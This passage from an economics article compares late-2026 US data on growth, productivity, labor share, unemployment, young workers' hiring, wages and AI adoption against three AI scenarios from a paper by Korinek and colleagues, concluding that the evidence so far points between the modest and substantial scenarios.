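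Anthropic put most of the same questions to 1,334 of its employees. According to a Korean summary of the results, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), their median answers imply growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the public. The typical employee's views about AI therefore imply faster growth than the extreme scenario, at least in this model. Both figures are calculated from survey answers, and the employee figure is not a forecast by the company.

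*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), by the same five economists listed in a different order, reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong.

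The unemployment results are some evidence for Cunningham's view that the disagreement is about AI and not about economics. The growth results are not evidence for it, because Anthropic ran both groups' answers through the same economic model, so differences of opinion about economics could not show up.

Beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap in growth, according to the Korean summary. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Anthropic's employees may know better than most people what the newest models can do, but they work at a company that builds AI, and many write software, which is among the work AI does best. Their time savings are therefore a poor guide to how much time AI would save a teacher or a shop manager, whose tasks count just as much toward GDP growth in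 the model.

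## What the data show so far

American statistics from late 2026 are compatible with all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which have had little time to diverge since mid-2026. The scenarios become easier to tell apart during 2027, and most official figures for that year will arrive in early 2028.

### What each scenario implies for 2027

The paper tabulates results only for the start of 2030, but its curves and equations also give figures for earlier dates. The calculations below assume that everyone who loses a job immediately finds another, so they slightly overstate growth in the extreme scenario.

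| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instances AI performs, January 2027, percent | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Task instances AI performs, January 2028, percent | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| GDP growth, second half of 2026, annual rate, percent | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| GDP growth during 2027, percent | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Labor share, January 2028, percent of income | 59.7 | 58.7 | 56.1 |
| Cognitive jobs lost from mid-2026 to January 2028, percent of all jobs | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

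Growth of 7 percent during 2027 would be easy to notice, because no calendar year since the 1980s has reached that rate. The modest and substantial scenarios are much harder to tell apart, because their growth rates differ by only about one percentage point in 2027, and growth ordinarily varies by more than that.

Unemployment rises later than growth does. In the extreme scenario, the cognitive jobs that disappear by January 2028 amount to 2.3 percent of all jobs. Even if none of those workers had found other work by then, the unemployment rate would be only about 6 percent. Most of the rise to 11.9 percent comes in 2028 and 2029.

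Axios notes that separate economic shocks might also obscure the early signs before the scenarios diverge more sharply. For example, a recession in 2027 could make growth in the extreme scenario look like growth in the substantial scenario, and make the extreme scenario's unemployment look like a result of the recession.

### Growth and productivity

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). For the second half of the year, the modest scenario happens to imply growth of 2.2 percent and the extreme scenario 4.3 percent. Someone who judged by a single quarter could therefore have switched from the modest scenario to the extreme one within three months.

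Quarterly growth is too erratic to distinguish between the scenarios. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) gives rates of 0.1 percent for the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent for the second and 0.2 percent for the fourth. The estimates also change after publication. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent, and the later revision was larger than the gap between the modest and substantial scenarios.

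Productivity is a better indicator of AI's effects because it excludes growth that comes only from more hours of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, as output grew and hours stayed the same.

Productivity rose 2.4 percent over four quarters. That is well above the average of 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019, but only slightly above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so most of the improvement on the 2010s can't be due to language models.

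In the same release, output per hour among nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent over the year, and profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent. These figures fit the start of the extreme scenario, in which productivity grows fast and most of the gain goes to owners. But manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same year, and one good year for corporations could have many causes. If AI is responsible, the growth should continue through 2027 and be strongest in the industries that use AI most.

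Under the paper's own model, AI's effect should still be small. Its equations imply that AI had raised GDP by a total of 0.6 to 1.3 percent by mid-2026, depending on the scenario, or at most about half a percentage point a year over two and a half years.

Furman was similarly cautious in November, calling the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that data center construction and the accompanying stock market boom had together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. This increase differs from the effect in the model because it comes from spending on AI and from shareholders feeling richer, and it would occur even if the data centers turned out to be useless.

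How the economy would grow without AI is also uncertain, because nobody can observe it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the labor force grows 0.33 percent a year, but *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey 2026) reports that it shrank by 1 million people in the year to November 2026. That is a fall of about 0.6 percent. If it continued, growth without AI would be nearly a percentage point lower than the model's 2 percent, and 2 percent growth would already be a sign that something was raising productivity.

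### Why the official labor share is below 60 percent

The labor share fell from 53 percent in the second quarter to 52.7 percent in the third, the lowest in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that dates to 1947. The model starts at 60 percent, which makes it look as though workers have already lost half of what they lose in the extreme scenario.

The official figure for workers' share of output and the model's 60 percent measure different things. The official figure covers only the nonfarm business sector. It leaves out government, where pay accounts for most of recorded output, so including public employees such as teachers and police officers would raise the share. The official measure of output also includes sales taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners. The model's 60 percent covers the whole economy, and the model has no government sector or sales taxes.

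If the starting value were 53 percent instead of 60, the paper's productivity formula would give a gain about 12 percent smaller from the same AI, a modest difference.

The change in the labor share distinguishes the scenarios better than its level does. In the extreme scenario, the share falls by about three points between mid-2026 and January 2028, compared with less than one point in the substantial scenario. The official share fell by roughly 0.3 points in the third quarter, which is close to the extreme scenario's initial pace. But the share also falls in any quarter when productivity jumps and pay doesn't keep up, and it had been declining for decades before language models were in use. A three-point fall by early 2028 would be much stronger evidence for the extreme scenario.

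### Unemployment and slow hiring

The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.2 percent in June. These rates are slightly above the 3.8 percent that the model treats as normal, so comparisons with the scenarios should again use changes instead of levels.

Unemployment fell in November only because 178,000 people left the labor force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) puts average job growth for the year at 71,000 a month, which is low compared with recent years.

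Fast growth with little hiring resembles a mild version of the Euronews headline. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that the surge in productivity could explain the sluggish job gains, since firms that produce more with the same hours have less need to recruit. But something other than AI could have caused the surge, and there are at least two other possible explanations for the sluggish job gains.

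One explanation for slow hiring is that few additional people are available to hire. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, average growth of 47,000 jobs a month is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. The other explanation is that demand for workers is weak because borrowing is expensive. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributes the possible slowdown in hiring to elevated interest rates and inflation.

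The industries that cut jobs also don't fit the model well. In the scenarios, cognitive occupations shrink while employers of cooks and drivers struggle to find staff. In November, leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000, while financial activities lost only 5,000. In October, employment rose in professional and business services, which include many of the office jobs most exposed to AI. Monthly industry figures are a crude test because every industry employs both office staff and manual workers, but they provide little evidence that AI is causing the slow hiring.

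### Workers most exposed to AI

A more direct test is to compare people whose work AI does with people whose work it doesn't. Anthropic researchers did this using observed exposure, which also supplies the model's starting value for what AI can do. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest exposure, including programmers and customer service representatives, with the 30 percent who had none, such as cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. The Current Population Survey records the last occupation of unemployed people, so the researchers could follow unemployment in both groups.

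Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, unemployment among the most exposed workers has risen very slightly relative to the others, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the rise from zero. They estimated that their method would detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. A downturn for office workers as large as the one after 2008 would double the exposed group's unemployment from 3 to 6 percent, so it should be clearly visible.

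The extreme scenario would not yet be visible. By January 2027, it reduces cognitive employment by about 0.7 percent from mid-2026, which could raise unemployment among cognitive workers by at most about 0.7 points. By January 2028 the reduction is 3.7 percent, which the method should detect. In the substantial scenario, the reduction by then is only about 1 percent, at the edge of what the method can detect. The most exposed quarter of workers would presumably be affected more than the average cognitive worker, so both effects might be visible somewhat sooner.

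The two groups differ in much besides AI, which weakens the comparison. The exposed workers earn 47 percent more on average and are far more likely to have a graduate degree. High interest rates, for instance, could hurt construction workers more than accountants and so hide a rise in unemployment among accountants. The method would also miss any damage that AI did to both groups equally, such as through a general fall in consumer spending.

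In July 2026, McCrory argued that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment, relying partly on an updated version of this comparison. Lichtenberg reports that, in the newer data, the position of workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude still had not worsened relative to other workers. McCrory also noted that job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and that employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades.

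His explanation was that AI's abilities are uneven. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's catalog, and complex work still needs people to direct it and catch its mistakes. He added that users with more expertise succeed more often and recover better when the AI goes wrong. This would explain why experienced staff keep their jobs, though it is less reassuring for people who don't yet have that expertise.

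The data support McCrory's conclusion about the past. They are much weaker evidence for or against Dario Amodei's warning of unemployment between 10 and 20 percent, because even the extreme scenario would have produced no visible rise by July 2026.

### Young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment for some people concerns those starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied records from the payroll company ADP for their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 6 to 16 percent, mainly because firms were hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

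The Anthropic researchers found something similar in the Current Population Survey. In a typical month, about 2 percent of people aged 22 to 25 start a job in an occupation with no exposure, and this rate has been stable. The rate at which they start jobs in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. Since ChatGPT's release, the decline has averaged 14 percent relative to 2022. It is only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such decline.

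Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations hasn't risen, which is consistent with the decline in hiring. The survey doesn't count graduates as unemployed programmers if they have never worked as programmers, or as unemployed if they go back to college. Some of those who weren't hired may also have stayed in their old jobs or found work in other occupations.

The dispute is about what caused the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in 2022, and technology companies ended their pandemic hiring boom the same year. Both would reduce the hiring of young programmers even without AI, but they are a less convincing explanation for a decline that continues for years or extends to customer service.

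In the model, AI would also reduce hiring first. Even in the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by only about a quarter of a percent a month on average in 2027. More people than that normally quit each month, so most employers could shrink by leaving some positions empty. People who already have jobs would notice little, while applicants would find fewer openings.

A small overall effect on employment can be a large one for young workers. The paper's equations imply that by mid-2026 AI had reduced cognitive employment by 0.3 to 0.8 percent, compared with an economy without AI. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 7 percent of cognitive jobs and bear the whole reduction, their employment would be 4 to 11 percent lower, a range that overlaps with the Stanford estimate. That estimate is consistent with both the modest and the extreme scenarios, so it can't show which is coming.

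### Wages

Evidence on pay is more limited. Korinek and colleagues describe the findings on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed and cite two papers from 2025. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Jaime Sanz-Espín state their conclusion in their title, *AI is already eroding wages*. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours in Danish records.

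Both findings could be right. If firms offer new staff less but don't change existing employees' pay, average earnings hardly change for several years. Denmark also differs from the United States in wage bargaining and support for unemployed people, so a small effect there doesn't rule out a larger one in America.

Two national pay figures can't settle the question because neither separates cognitive from other occupations, and in the model the two groups' wages move in opposite directions. According to Rainey, hourly wages rose 3 percent in the year to November while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker could buy slightly less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader measure, which also counts benefits and bonuses, rose 4.2 percent in the year to the third quarter, or 0.7 percent after inflation.

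### How fast AI use is spreading

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Korinek and colleagues put the share of all businesses at 18 percent in late 2025, so adoption grew by roughly 40 percent in about a year.

The most useful comparison available so far is probably between recent growth in adoption and the growth in each scenario during the model's first year. From mid-2026 to mid-2027, the diffusion share rises by 23 percent in the modest scenario, 56 percent in the substantial one and 89 percent in the extreme one. Recent growth in adoption is between the first two and well below the third.

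The comparison is rough because the Census Bureau counts firms, not tasks. Growth in the number of firms using AI could greatly understate growth in use if earlier adopters now use AI for much more of their work, or overstate it if most new adopters are only trying AI out.

In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, published in November 2026, Gallup reports that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 percent, fewer than a third of those users, used it daily.

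These figures fit the model's starting estimate that people use AI for about a tenth of the tasks it can affect. For that share to reach the extreme scenario's 60 percent by 2030, daily use would have to become normal in most office jobs, and people would have to hand over much more of each day's work. Employers could make part of this change quickly by building AI agents into the software their staff already use, because an agent that processes invoices overnight, for example, doesn't require staff to change their habits.

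### A small effect or the start of a large one

The quiet labor market could mean that AI's effects will stay small or that a large change has only just begun. The labor market would probably be quiet at this stage in either case, so this is only weak evidence for one over the other. An economist who gave the extreme scenario a 5 percent chance in the summer of 2026 has no reason to lower that figure much just because unemployment was still 4 percent in November.

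The history of offshoring partly supports the first reading. A prominent study estimated that firms could move about a quarter of American jobs abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had seen healthy growth. Employers don't always adopt a cheaper way of doing a task, and when they do, they don't always need fewer people. But the comparison with AI is limited, because AI models improve every few months, while a worker abroad in 2010 was about as capable as one in 2005.

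The pace of AI adoption is better evidence of which scenario is unfolding than the unemployment rate, because the scenarios differ on adoption from the start. For now, it points to an outcome between the modest and substantial scenarios. The fall in hiring of young workers and the jump in corporate productivity hint at a larger effect, but each has plausible causes other than AI.

Better measurement could bring an answer sooner. Anthropic's policy framework calls for more money for the statistical agencies, regular surveys of how intensively people use AI, and productivity figures that separate heavy users from light ones. It also proposes requiring AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their products. This last proposal would help most in measuring the share of tasks people actually do with AI, which official surveys miss. That share nearly triples during 2027 in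 the extreme scenario and rises by about a third in the modest one.
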